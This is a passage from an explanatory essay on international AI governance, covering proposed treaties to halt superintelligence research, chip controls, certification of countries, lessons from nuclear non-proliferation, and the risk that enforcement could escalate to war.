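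Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that would help build superintelligence. They cite evidence that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about two chips after two years to keep the same control, and eventually they would have to watch home computers. To detect violations of the research ban, inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. This would be intrusive, but only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

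Such a low limit makes sense mainly if AI itself is the danger. A government that feared only its rival could accept a much higher limit, as long as it kept the two countries roughly level. Scher and colleagues expect some governments to support a halt for other reasons, such as preventing war or mass unemployment. They also admit that the United States would give up its lead and that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

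A treaty between the United States and China alone wouldn't be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They propose denying chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty, then using sanctions and, if those failed, other means "to disrupt, slow, or impede" development.

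A company that moved to a non-member country to escape the treaty could therefore take its plans, but it could not lawfully take its chips. It would be harder to stop its researchers from leaving. If a few hundred of them settled in a country that already had enough chips, the treaty could fail, so members might need exit controls on people. The treaty does much more to prevent arbitrage while chips are scarce and training needs a lot of them.

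### Lessons from nuclear non-proliferation

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons by 1967 could keep them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built their own, while North Korea joined, cheated and announced its withdrawal in 2003. Still, far more countries could have built the bomb than did.

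Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments treat AI chips somewhat like uranium, tracking them and keeping them from terrorists and rogue states. That could stop a small country from becoming a haven for dangerous training. It wouldn't stop people there from using a stolen model, because model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied. It also wouldn't limit the major powers, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect to restrain one another by threatening sabotage.

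Inspecting AI may also reveal too much. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI look so similar, and are so widespread, that inspectors would have to examine a country's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but think superintelligence could be an exception, because training it would take enormous data centres that governments could keep separate from military computers. That will stop being true if developers learn to spread training across many small sites.

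Vaynman and Volpe would settle for making military AI recognisable, through watermarks or special hardware. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards. Companies would have reason to join because governments might pay more for approved products and shut unapproved ones out of valuable markets. But these standards would not limit the size of the AI a company could build.

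### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues suggest using trade to influence non-member countries. An international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, by checking whether their governments enforced minimum standards for civilian AI. Members would refuse imports that contained or relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling chips to those countries.

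In a similar case from aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration found in May 2021 that Mexico's regulator didn't meet international safety standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. The restriction gave the airlines a reason to want a stricter regulator at home.

For a company, certification turns many countries' local rules into something close to a worldwide market-based rule. A company that moved to an uncertified country would lose its customers in every certified one, so it would move only if it earned less from those customers than it would spend on complying.

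Certification has much less effect on a project that doesn't need foreign customers. An army that wants AI for its own use has no exports to lose, and Trager and colleagues deliberately left military AI out of their plan. The import ban could also be hard to enforce, because a customs officer inspecting a toy may not be able to tell whether an uncertified AI helped to design it.

### Could enforcement start the war it is meant to prevent?

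Countries have used force against suspected nuclear programmes before. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding its nuclear programme in secret. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. Iraq and Iran both belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had no nuclear weapons, while China has hundreds.

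A treaty could make force somewhat less dangerous by requiring evidence and a public warning first. A strike that follows a failed inspection is less likely to look like the start of a general war than an unexplained one. But this helps mainly against smaller countries. If China or the United States broke the treaty, only the other would be strong enough to enforce it, and the two would again be threatening each other's data centres.

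Katzke and Futerman think states would rarely need force because they would understand that racing was against their own interests. That may be true of governments that share Katzke and Futerman's view of the danger, but enforcement is meant for governments that don't.

Economic pressure can also escalate to war. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and Japan, which expected to grow weaker as its reserves ran down, attacked Pearl Harbor that December. The two-period model would not have predicted this attack, because Japan's chances of winning were poor from the start. In the model, the stronger side offers everything it can for peace, but Washington was demanding that Japan withdraw from China. A state with an even chance of winning today and a one in ten chance later will attack if its rival offers it less than 0.9 of today's prize.

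Chip controls and trade bans could have the same effect if they weaken a country and offer it nothing in return. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would offer its members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. For China, that might mean more American chips in exchange for letting inspectors see how it uses them.
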